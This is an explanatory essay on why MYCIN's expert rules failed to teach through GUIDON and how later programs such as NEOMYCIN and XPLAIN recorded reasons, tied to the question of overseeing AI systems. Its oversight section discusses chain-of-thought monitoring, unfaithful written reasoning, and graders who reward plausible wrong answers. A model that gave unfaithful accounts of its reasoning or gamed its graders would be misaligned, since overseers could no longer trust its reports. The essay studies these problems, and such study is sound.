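# Why expert performance knowledge fails to teach, and what that means for AI oversight

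## Expert systems, language models and the people who check them

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying knowledge its builders collected from human specialists. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text. Both can reach correct answers that their users could not have reached alone. Can a system that gets answers right also give people what they need to learn from it, or to check it?

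Performance knowledge is whatever a person or program uses to reach correct answers, whether or not they can explain why those answers are correct. Most native speakers of English put "big" before "red" in "the big red bus", but few could state a rule for it. This inability doesn't matter in conversation, but it does when someone wants to learn the skill or has to decide whether to act on an answer they could not have worked out. Researchers at Stanford University encountered the problem of teaching such knowledge in the late 1970s, with a medical program named MYCIN. Anyone who relies on a language model for work beyond their competence now faces the problem of checking its answers.

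### How MYCIN reached an answer

MYCIN advised physicians on which drug to give a patient with a bacterial infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that this choice is difficult largely because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. The physician has to choose from early clues, such as how the organism reacts to a stain, its shape, and whether it grows without oxygen. William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man whose blood culture had grown an unidentified rod-shaped organism. After about fifty questions, the program listed four probable organisms and recommended a single drug, gentamicin, to cover all four, along with the dose.

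The program's two main parts were a knowledge base, which held the medical knowledge, and an inference engine, which applied it to the patient. Most of the knowledge base consisted of if/then rules that the builders had drawn out of specialists, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 036 is typical: if the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

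The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the hypothesis is certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A factor of 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances. The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor, and MYCIN attached a factor to every fact about the patient.

Edward Shortliffe, who built the first version of MYCIN for his doctoral dissertation, explains in *Details of the Consultation System* how the program calculated the strength of a conclusion. For example, a rule with a strength of 0.8 might assign an organism to a family of bacteria if three conditions hold. If the conditions have values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the premise gets the lowest value, 0.6, and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. (The rule would fail if any condition had a value of 0.2 or below.) When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths X and Y, MYCIN combined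 them as X + Y(1 − X). Each new piece of support closes part of the remaining distance to 1, so a second rule contributing 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74.

The builders had more trouble with contrary evidence. At first they added up the evidence for a hypothesis and subtracted the total evidence against it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how eight or nine favourable rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and one unfavourable rule at 0.8 would then lower it to 0.199, just under the threshold. For evidence of opposite signs, Van Melle replaced the subtraction with (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)), which leaves the same hypothesis above 0.99.

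Most certainty factors combine likelihood with the harm of missing something, even though they look like probabilities. One rule points to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns. Several other organisms can infect a burn, but *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave it extra weight. A reader cannot tell from the number alone how much of it reflects that caution. The builders knew of several theoretical objections to the scheme but mostly did not address them, largely because the program was making excellent decisions.

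MYCIN's inference engine mainly ran rules backward, from a goal to the facts that would settle it, a method known as backward chaining. An engine can also run rules forward, from the known facts to whatever follows from them. Every MYCIN consultation began with one goal rule: if the patient has an organism that requires therapy, compile a list of possible drugs and choose the best. To test that condition, the engine looked up the rules for concluding whether an organism requires therapy. One of these, Rule 090, covers organisms associated with significant disease, so the significance of the organism became a new goal. Under Rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. To apply that rule, the engine needed the site of the culture. No rule could supply the site, so the engine displayed a question about it on the physician's screen.

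Most of the questions arose this way, at the end of a chain of rules that led back to the goal. For laboratory results, which a physician might already have, the program asked first and used rules only if the physician did not know. The order of the questions depended partly on how the rules happened to be ordered on internal lists. Physicians found it annoying when the basic questions did not come first, so the builders made the program ask a few standard ones at the start.

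As it ran, MYCIN stored a trace, a record of its steps. A physician could inspect the trace by typing WHY instead of answering a question. In one exchange, the question is whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The first WHY brings up a rule for deciding whether the organism is a contaminant. A second brings up the rule that needs this result, under which an organism from a sterile source that is not a contaminant indicates significant disease, with a strength of 0.9. A third leads to Rule 090 and the need for therapy. The command HOW worked in the other direction, from a conclusion to the rule or answer that had established it.

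### How a language model is trained

A language model acquires its knowledge from text, without anyone writing that knowledge down as rules. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and run text through it in short pieces called tokens. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token; it is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0. Predicting medical textbooks, computer programs and court judgments well requires much of the knowledge in them, so the network acquires much of that content in training. The result is a set of weights, with no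 list of statements like Rule 036.

This stage is called pretraining. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a problem and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic test such as running a piece of code. The procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

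Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, so the model can use a partial result it has written in the next step. In training, the reward often depends only on the final answer. Under an alternative called process supervision, the grader scores the individual steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, says this method could improve safety, but it may mean training the written reasoning itself, which could make the text a worse guide to what the model is doing.

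A language model's written reasoning can look much like MYCIN's trace, but it is produced differently. MYCIN logged each rule as its inference engine applied it, so barring a programming error, the trace was faithful, meaning that it reported what actually produced the answer. A model's written reasoning is further output from the same network that produces the answer, and readers of the text don't see the numerical computation behind each token. Nothing in the training just described guarantees that this reasoning is faithful.

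### What an overseer does

An overseer is a person or a weaker model that must decide whether a more capable system's work is acceptable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this job as detecting problems, which in its *Technical primer* (2026) include mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with some autonomy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, divides their oversight into tracking what they do while in use and working out what happened after an incident. Developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block an action before it does harm.

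Written reasoning is attractive to overseers because it is in human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, recommends research into monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go undetected. How well this works may depend on how developers build the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the effects of network architecture, pretraining, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text.

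An overseer who knows as much as the system can redo the work and compare the results. A specialist in infectious disease could have checked MYCIN this way, but the physicians who most needed the program had no specialist to call. Waiting for the outcome is a poor substitute, because a patient may recover despite the wrong drug or die despite the right one, and the outcome is known only after the decision. Some problems have answers that are easy to check. Finding a divisor of a very large number can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed one takes a single division. A diagnosis or a research plan rarely comes with such a test, and without one the overseer has to rely on the reasons the system gives.

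The overseer's mistakes can also feed back into the system. When people or weaker models grade answers during reinforcement learning, a grader who prefers a plausible wrong answer to an awkward right one trains the model to give plausible answers, whether or not they are right. Researchers have therefore begun to study weak overseers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI, tests a weaker model monitoring a stronger one, with or without access to the stronger model's written reasoning, and varies how much computation the weaker model can use. Another approach is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

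### Solving, reporting, justifying and teaching

People use "explanation" to mean different things, and the organism in the blood culture illustrates the differences. Solving the problem means correctly concluding that this organism signals a disease in need of treatment. Reporting the steps means listing what led to that conclusion: the culture came from blood, blood is normally sterile, the organism was not a contaminant, and a rule with a strength of 0.9 therefore applied. MYCIN's explanations reported steps in this way. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes them as showing how a request for data relates to a goal, how one goal leads to another and how the program achieves a goal.

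To justify the answer, someone has to supply the rule's support knowledge, the facts and causal arguments that make it a good rule. Healthy people carry bacteria on the skin and in the throat and stool, so growing bacteria from those sites is weak evidence of infection. Blood normally contains none, so an organism found there has either invaded the patient or got into the sample during collection or in the laboratory. The rule needs its clause about contaminants to account for the second possibility.

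Teaching is meant to prepare a student for the next patient. The student has to remember to ask, at the right moment, whether a sample is contaminated, and know how to find out, such as by taking several samples and seeing how many grow the organism. The teacher also has to know something about the student. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* lists the questions that kept coming up in research on tutoring programs: what knowledge to teach, how to find out what the student already knows, and how to improve the student's performance.

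Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A faithful report of a lucky guess does not justify the answer. A sound textbook argument may justify an answer that the system reached another way, which makes the argument an after-the-fact explanation. Language models make the tasks easy to confuse because they produce reports, justifications and lessons in the same fluent prose. Which one an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone looking for signs of bad intent needs a faithful report, while someone deciding whether gentamicin is the right drug needs only a good justification, wherever it came from.

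MYCIN's builders expected the same rules to work for both giving advice and teaching. In 1974 they thought it quite likely that medical students would make up a large share of the program's regular users and would learn simply by asking for advice and then for the reasons behind it. Within two years Clancey had begun work on GUIDON, a program meant to teach students using MYCIN's rules.

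## What GUIDON could not teach from MYCIN's rules

GUIDON was running by early 1979. A student using it acted as consultant on a case MYCIN had already solved. The program gave the patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and the student asked for more facts and proposed organisms that might be causing the infection. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (1979), Clancey explains that GUIDON compared the student's questions with MYCIN's, and the student's conclusions with those MYCIN had reached from the same facts.

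There were good reasons to expect GUIDON to teach well from MYCIN's rules. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) cites two formal evaluations of MYCIN's choice of drugs, one for meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord) and one for bacteria in the blood. In both, MYCIN did about as well as the infectious-disease faculty at Stanford's medical school. GUIDON also needed less than an hour of preparation for each hour of teaching, while designers of earlier medical teaching programs could spend a week on a 20-minute lesson. It could discuss any case MYCIN could solve, and MYCIN's library already held more than 100 cases.

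### How GUIDON followed a student

GUIDON had about 200 tutoring rules, which its builders kept separate from MYCIN's roughly 450 medical rules. The tutoring rules never mentioned a disease or a drug. For example, if a single medical rule had settled the current topic, the lesson hadn't yet covered that rule, and the student had very probably used it already, one tutoring rule had GUIDON state the medical rule and its conclusion without questioning the student. Because the teaching method didn't depend on the subject, the project could swap in other sets of rules. Adapting GUIDON to SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis, took about an hour.

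GUIDON decided what to discuss using an overlay model of the student, meaning that it treated the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's rules. For each rule, GUIDON estimated whether the student knew it and had used it.

In Clancey's example, a student proposes the organisms *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, *Neisseria meningitidis* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Three of MYCIN's rules point to *Pseudomonas* in this case, one for infections caught in hospital, one for a low white blood cell count and one for serious burns. The hospital and blood-count rules also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student did not mention. GUIDON therefore sets its belief that the student used each of those two rules to −0.70, on MYCIN's certainty-factor scale. This leaves the burns rule as the only likely source of the student's answer, so GUIDON raises its belief that the student used that rule by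 0.40. It then asks which facts in the case point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. Clancey picked these numbers by hand, and experience with MYCIN suggested that their exact values mattered little.

An overlay cannot represent anything MYCIN lacked. The method assumes that the student knows nothing beyond MYCIN's rules and that only one line of reasoning leads to each conclusion. Clancey (1983), in *GUIDON*, acknowledges that neither assumption always holds. The program would have trouble interpreting a student who reasoned from a mistaken rule. It would also have trouble with a student who reasoned correctly from the idea of an "infant" or an "adolescent", because MYCIN recognised only ages in years.

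### What WHY and HOW left out

GUIDON's builders expected to get much of their teaching material from MYCIN's existing answers to WHY and HOW. In a 1983 paper, reprinted as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey analysed what went wrong. One consultation in the paper shows the difficulty clearly.

MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weakened. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen the immune response. A third produces Rule 543, under which *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* or *Pseudomonas* may be the cause of a patient's bacterial meningitis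 if the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids.

The physician answers that J. Smith is not a compromised host, and can later ask whether MYCIN considered steroids. MYCIN reports that the fourth clause of Rule 543 was false, that Rule 395 had established this, and that the answer to question 23 had settled the matter.

All of this is accurate, but a student may well wonder what steroids have to do with *E. coli*, and asking WHY repeatedly will not produce the answer. In MYCIN, WHY meant only "Which rule mentions this goal, and what does that rule conclude about?" Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out in 1976 that the program lacked the knowledge to answer the question in any other sense.

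A restated rule can even mislead. In a session that Clancey and colleagues published, GUIDON listed the fact that a patient's meningitis was "partially treated" as evidence that the infection was bacterial. Taken as a medical explanation, this suggests that antibiotics cause bacterial meningitis. In fact, antibiotics given before the consultation make a bacterial infection look less typical in spinal fluid tests, so MYCIN's other rules underestimate the chance of bacteria, and this rule partly corrects for that.

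GUIDON's builders attached notes to some of the rules. According to the note for the burns rule, the surface of a severe burn is sterile at first, then a mixture of bacteria colonises it, and gram-negative organisms dominate by the third day and have invaded the tissue beneath by the fifth. A student could learn a good deal from this note, but GUIDON could only print it. The program had no record of how the concepts in a rule fitted together, so it could not work out which step a student was missing or connect one rule to another based on the same idea.

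### The tetracycline rule and its missing cause

MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule was clear and made the program prescribe correctly. Clancey explains the reasoning behind it, none of which appeared in MYCIN's rules. In young children, the drug binds to growing bone (a process called chelation) and the permanent teeth discolour. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the physician should choose a different drug.

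Adding the missing causal steps is hard because each can be divided further. A complete account would have to say which molecules bind to the drug and under what conditions, and would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds, which few teachers could explain or would want to. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand. Most people are content to hear that tetracycline discolours children's teeth, because they already know why that is unwelcome. The explanation also fits a wider pattern, since physicians avoid many antibiotics because of unwanted effects such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. A tutor therefore needs to know both the causal steps and which of them a particular student needs.

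An explanation can help a student remember a rule without being true. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited that explanation. It still worked as a memory aid, but anyone who used it to judge whether the rule was sound would be relying on a false argument.

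Not every rule needs a causal story. Clancey found four kinds of justification behind MYCIN's rules:

- **Identification.** The rule classifies something by its properties, as Rule 036 does for *Bacteroides*.
- **World fact.** The rule depends on common knowledge, such as that male patients are not pregnant, or that a young man may be a military recruit living in crowded quarters where disease spreads easily.
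- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient has not received an adequate dose.
- **Cause.** The rule depends on a process, usually one in which an earlier problem leads to a disease.

For the first three kinds of rule, a teacher can state the property, fact or definition and move on. Causal rules need more explanation, which physicians cannot always give. Most of MYCIN's causal rules describe complications, where physicians know that one condition leads to another but don't understand exactly when or how, so even a perfect record of the support for those rules would have gaps.

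### Taking the steroids rule apart

Clancey used Rule 543, the steroids rule from J. Smith's consultation, as his main example to show what a student would need besides the rule itself. He sorted this missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support.

| Kind of knowledge | What it supplies for Rule 543 |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Before settling on a cause, look for facts that widen the list of possible causes. |
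| Structure | Taking steroids is one way of becoming a compromised host. The organisms in the rule are gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. |
| The rule itself | If the patient is taking steroids, suspect *E. coli* (strength 0.4), and also *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas*. |
| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

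The strategic entry contains no medicine, so it would suit a mechanic looking for a fault as well as a physician. The support entry applies only to steroids. Structural knowledge connects the two. A physician who has decided to look for facts that widen the list needs to know that weakened defences are such a fact, and that steroid treatment is an example.

This layer also lets a student learn several rules as one. Another MYCIN rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 (in thousands) to the same three organisms. The two rules share an explanation, though one concerns a drug and the other a laboratory number. A low count is a sign of leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, which weakens the patient's defences just as steroids do. Once students see that both kinds of patient are vulnerable to bacteria they already carry, they can work out the organisms for either. MYCIN had no entry for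 leukopenia, and its knowledge base did not state anywhere that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Clancey explains a rule about steroids with a more general idea, that the patient's defences are down, whereas explanations in chemistry usually move to finer detail. His reason is that a learner first wants to know what part steroids play in an infection. The general idea answers that question, though it leaves out how steroids act on the immune system.

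The clearest case is Rule 500, which interprets the amount of protein in the spinal fluid. It divides the possible values into five ranges and gives each a list of certainty factors for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. For example, a value below 41 counts against bacteria at 0.5 and in favour of a virus at 0.7. The table looks impossible to learn. When asked about it, the expert said that a value under 40 suggested a virus, and one over 100 suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. When asked for something more general, the expert said that low protein suggested an acute process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one. Both patterns arise because an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord stimulates protein production. The numbers were enough for MYCIN to use the rule, but a physician who wanted to check the table would have had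 to reconstruct this principle from them.

Clancey's paper also describes a small program meant to supply such principles. It related each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a standard story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, its explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Readers still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the brain's membranes. Most rules gave evidence for only one step of the story.

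### Plans hidden in the order of clauses

The alcoholism rule, Rule 535, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2) may be the cause. Only alcoholism points to these organisms, although all five conditions look like evidence for them.

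Clancey calls the age condition a screening clause. It stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Clauses in other rules make the program check that a complete blood count was taken before asking for the white cell count, which is part of it, or ask about surgery before neurosurgery. MYCIN's rule language had no way to mark what a clause was for. The builders also sometimes wrote the same kind of screen as a separate rule. The program performed equally well either way, so they didn't have to settle on one form.

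The first three conditions of Rule 535 set the context, and their order matters. Reordering them would not change the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN checked conditions one at a time, so the order in which an author wrote them determined what the program investigated next. Clancey traced this effect across the rule base and found a plan. MYCIN established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible approach that a student could use, but MYCIN could not explain why it considered meningitis before bacteria, because the plan existed only in the order of the conditions.

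MYCIN had no plan for the order in which it considered particular bacteria. It tried the rules in numerical order, which was the order in which the builders had entered them. In one consultation it asked about crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. A physician would normally pursue one suspicion at a time, but MYCIN asked three other questions between those about alcoholism and the spleen, which both concern *Diplococcus*.

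Some of the order in MYCIN's trace reflects good medical sense and some is an accident of data entry, but a student watching the trace can't tell which is which. A student who imitated all of it would pick up habits that no physician had recommended.

### The student who mentioned the patient's age

These hidden roles caused trouble when GUIDON had to judge a student's reasoning. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986), Clancey describes an exchange about a 34-year-old patient, which he calls "a pivotal example". When asked to name an organism that might be causing the infection, the student typed *Neisseria meningitidis*. GUIDON asked which facts pointed to it. The student typed "age", and the program replied that the patient's age was not evidence for this conclusion.

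Clancey was surprised, because MYCIN had a rule to the contrary. Under Rule 507, a patient between 15 and 55 with bacterial meningitis may be infected with *Diplococcus* (0.75) or *Neisseria* (0.74) if no organisms were visible on the stain and the patient has no head injury. The student's answer agreed with this rule.

GUIDON rejected the answer because MYCIN did not yet have everything it needed to apply the rule. At that point MYCIN had drawn no conclusion about the organism, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student offered. Rule 507 did not mark age as the most important condition.

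Having GUIDON accept any fact that appears in a relevant rule would not have worked. The alcoholism rule, Rule 535, also mentions age, but knowing only that a patient is 34 gives no reason to think of *Diplococcus* through that rule. To treat the two cases differently, the program would need a record that age is evidence in Rule 507 and a screen in Rule 535.

The student was also using a different method from MYCIN's. From the patient's age and a few early signs, the student had probably thought of meningitis and jumped to a likely organism. People often reason this way, forming a hypothesis early and then looking for facts to test it. MYCIN had to work down through infection, meningitis and bacteria before it considered any organism. To recognise the student's answer as reasonable, GUIDON would have needed a description of both methods, and the rules contained neither.

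Clancey's evidence comes from close study of one rule base of some 400 rules, conversations with physicians, and sample dialogues. It is strong evidence that the knowledge was missing, since anyone can read Rule 543 and see that it contains nothing about the immune system, but much weaker evidence about how much the gaps harm learning. His final report on the project, which covers 1979 to 1985, describes no controlled trial of GUIDON with students, and the formal evaluations cited earlier tested MYCIN's advice. The best-documented session involved one second-year medical student, who spent almost four hours on a single case with Clancey sitting beside him. Clancey and colleagues mention that a student who had run out of ideas went down the list of factors in the printed handbook. No one compared students who had learned from GUIDON with students who had learned from a textbook, a teacher,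 or a version of the program with the missing knowledge restored.

Some of the trouble also came from the tutor's design. GUIDON discussed one goal at a time and treated facts that did not bear on that goal as irrelevant. A more forgiving program with the same rules might have told the student that age would matter later, but it still could not have explained why steroids point to *E. coli*.

### Why the steps were missing

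When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't. They gave other justifications so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they consciously went through. People often called rules like MYCIN's "compiled knowledge", by analogy with a compiler, which translates a computer program from a readable form into one that runs efficiently. Clancey thought this analogy was mostly wrong, because it suggests that the experts had reasoned through every step and then condensed the result.

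His explanation is that ordinary cases never call for those steps. Tetracycline binds to growing bone in every young child, so a physician choosing a drug has no reason to think about it. The patient's age does vary, and the rule tests for it. Over years of practice, the physician learns to connect age directly with the decision. The rule's author then writes down that connection, and since the program gives the right answer, nothing prompts anyone to add more.

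Clancey doesn't report how many physicians he asked or how often they failed, so this is an observation from working with a few experts. Researchers have studied such omissions more systematically in other fields. In 1993, Clancey also revisited his account of what the rules represented. Still, the observation matters for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by interviewing experts more thoroughly, because if a physician can no longer recall the justification, even a better interviewer may get only a reconstruction.

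Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program would reason through the causes instead, but he saw that physicians can't directly confirm many of the steps in an infection. They usually infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis, so the route is of little use in reaching one. They reason about causes when something is unusual. If *Streptococcus viridans*, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in the heart, a physician will ask how it got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently. Physicians also use causal arguments to check that a finished diagnosis is coherent. A student who worked through the whole causal model for every ordinary patient would be very slow.

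A set of rules that works well for reaching answers may not be a good way to record the reasons for those answers. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge, stating the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts.

### Knowing when to break a rule

MYCIN performed well without support knowledge, but the people who maintained it needed that knowledge, as teachers did. Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the original authors working out what the clauses in their rules were for. They found that the meanings of some terms had drifted. The term "significant," applied to an organism, had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination. This did no harm to the answers, but it made the rules harder to understand and change. A physician new to the project who wanted to revise the protein table would first have needed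 to learn why its numbers were right.

A physician who knows the reason for a rule can also recognize when the rule stops applying. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. The rule forbids it, and a physician who knows only the rule can't tell how much harm the drug would do. A physician who also knows that the rule exists to prevent discoloured teeth can see that the child's life matters more, and prescribe the drug.

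Sometimes a rule fails because the world has changed. A few years before Clancey wrote, cases of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by going to the San Joaquin Valley, so a visit there was a useful clue, but these patients hadn't been. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organism from the Valley to the Bay Area. The disease itself hadn't changed, and a physician who understood how people came into contact with the fungus could make sense of the new cases. MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them. A trace of its reasoning about such a patient could have been complete and accurate, with every rule properly applied, without showing that people could now catch the disease without visiting the Valley.

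## How later programs were built to explain and teach

MYCIN's rules contained neither the reasons behind them nor the plan for using them, so anyone who wanted a program to teach had to get that knowledge elsewhere. Clancey's group at Stanford took MYCIN apart and rebuilt it. William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a computer write an advisory program and record why it wrote each part. Michael Wick and William Thompson used a separate program to compose explanations. John Anderson, Albert Corbett and Kenneth Koedinger, at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote rules for students from the start.

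### Taking the method out of the medicine

Physicians consulted MYCIN about patients they already suspected of having an infection such as meningitis. A student first has to learn when to suspect one. Clancey and Letsinger therefore built their new program, NEOMYCIN, around complaints such as headache and fever, and added other disorders that cause these complaints, such as tumours and injuries. MYCIN's plan of starting with "infection" and working down to specific diseases did not suit this wider range, because nobody can check every possible disease that way.

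They found a better plan in the teaching of Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford for explaining things well. Beckett's advice on how to think through a case hardly mentioned medicine. Clancey quotes Beckett telling students to ask general questions early and warning them against "leaving out the important things on top". The advice also helped Clancey, who often lacked the medical knowledge to work through a case but now knew to look for the serious causes and the common ones, and could ask what they were.

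In NEOMYCIN this procedure is separate from the medical facts. It consists of 75 metarules, which are rules for choosing what to do next, grouped into 29 tasks. No metarule names a disease or a symptom. Under one metarule, if two diseases under consideration differ in some feature, the program should ask a question that separates them. To apply it, the program looks up the features in its medical knowledge, which holds a family tree of diseases, a network of causes, and facts such as how far each disease spreads and how long it lasts.

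Clancey and Letsinger print a run of the program on the case of Mike, a four-year-old boy with double vision. Double vision immediately suggests meningitis, with a certainty factor of 0.7. It also suggests raised pressure in the brain, and so a mass such as a tumour or an abscess (0.72). The program asks how long the signs have lasted, and the answer of 13 days favours a chronic form of meningitis. When the user adds that Mike has a headache, the program asks about a stiff neck, because the two together point to meningitis, and the certainty factor for meningitis rises to 0.91. Next it asks about fever, to check that there is an infection at all. Chronic meningitis and a brain abscess are both long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess stays in one place, so the program asks about signs of localised damage. It asks about risk factors for particular organisms only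 after these questions.

A student who asks why NEOMYCIN is asking about localised damage can now learn that the question separates two diseases under consideration. The explanation program also skips routine steps. It mentions a task only when the focus changes, for example from a list of hypotheses to a single one. In preliminary runs, NEOMYCIN's results were comparable to MYCIN's, and it asked fewer questions.

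This rebuilding took many hours with the original rule authors. MYCIN's builders had followed, but never stated, the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, with less weight, when there is also laboratory evidence. Clancey and Letsinger had to extract it from 40 pairs of rules. Clancey warned that this kind of analysis could turn an expert into a "taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which takes patience and a lot of help.

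The project also left out most support knowledge. When physicians explained their reasoning, Clancey steered them towards strategy and away from what he called the "bottomless pit" of support. As a result, NEOMYCIN is much better equipped to explain why it asks about leukaemia at a particular point than why leukaemia makes a fungal infection more likely.

Even the strategy had gaps. The original metarules used two names for hypotheses, $HYP and $CURFOCUS. This didn't affect diagnosis, but the explanation program needed a record that the names were related, and the metarules didn't contain one. Clancey had made the same complaint about MYCIN's rules, and he conceded that such gaps would apparently keep appearing, because each new use of a body of knowledge needs distinctions that earlier uses did not.

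The evidence that students could learn the procedure is slight. Clancey's group analysed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it followed what Beckett taught. Clancey treats this as proof that someone can learn the method this way, but accepts that other students might not find it useful.

### Keeping a record while the program is written

Swartout (1983) argues in *XPLAIN* that designers know the reasons for a program's behaviour while they are writing it. A designer works out why a dose should fall when a patient's potassium is low, then writes an instruction to lower the dose. The program runs correctly without the reasoning, so nobody stores it. Swartout compares running such a program to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

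His example was digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses only slightly higher than the helpful one. Digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can start a fatal rhythm. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood has the same effect. An earlier program at MIT lowered the dose for patients with either condition. It could describe what it was doing but could not explain why a lower dose made sense.

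XPLAIN needs two kinds of input. The domain model holds facts, such as the effects of digitalis, potassium and calcium on the heart. The domain principles hold general methods, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition adds to one of its dangerous effects. A component called the automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal and breaks it into smaller ones until it reaches steps a computer can carry out. When it applies the principle about dangerous effects, it searches the domain model for conditions that fit, finds low potassium and high calcium, and writes a check for each.

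The result is a working advisory program and a record that links the program's steps to the principles and facts behind them. If a physician asks why the program lowers the dose, XPLAIN turns the relevant part of the record into English.

The notes that GUIDON's builders attached to MYCIN's rules could also give reasons, but nothing tied them to what the program did. A builder could change a rule and forget to update the note. XPLAIN generates both an instruction and its explanation from the same facts, so correcting a fact changes both once the automatic programmer runs again. Swartout says most of the principles written to anticipate sensitivity to digitalis would also work for any other drug, given a new set of facts.

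Because the instructions and their justifications both come from the domain model, a false fact in it will produce a wrong instruction and a coherent justification for it. The method also requires someone to state the facts and principles in advance. It could not have recovered the reasons for MYCIN's existing rules, which the people who wrote the rules often struggled to supply.

XPLAIN also had no way to detect when a user understood a word differently from how the program used it. This problem had come up in informal trials in the spring of 1979, when Swartout watched medical students and fellows use the older digitalis program and noted their questions. Some asked how the program calculated a figure or why it recommended something, and XPLAIN could handle questions of both kinds. Other questions were about the program's wording. One user, asked whether the patient's kidney function was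 stable, did not know whether "stable" covered kidneys that were abnormal but not getting worse.

### Composing a new argument for the answer

XPLAIN's record shows how an instruction came to be in the program, but this may not be the clearest case for a particular answer. Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, separate the two completely. They point out that a detailed trace suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. A good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add information the system never used, so they treat explaining as a problem in its own right. Their explainer takes the original line of reasoning and further knowledge of the subject, and produces a new argument for the same conclusion.

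MYCIN's alcoholism rule shows why this freedom is useful. A trace would list all five conditions, including the check that the patient is over 17. A reconstructed explanation could leave out the age check and describe how organisms from the mouth reach an alcoholic patient's lungs. Clancey's small program, which related MYCIN's meningitis rules to the stages of an infection, already worked somewhat like this.

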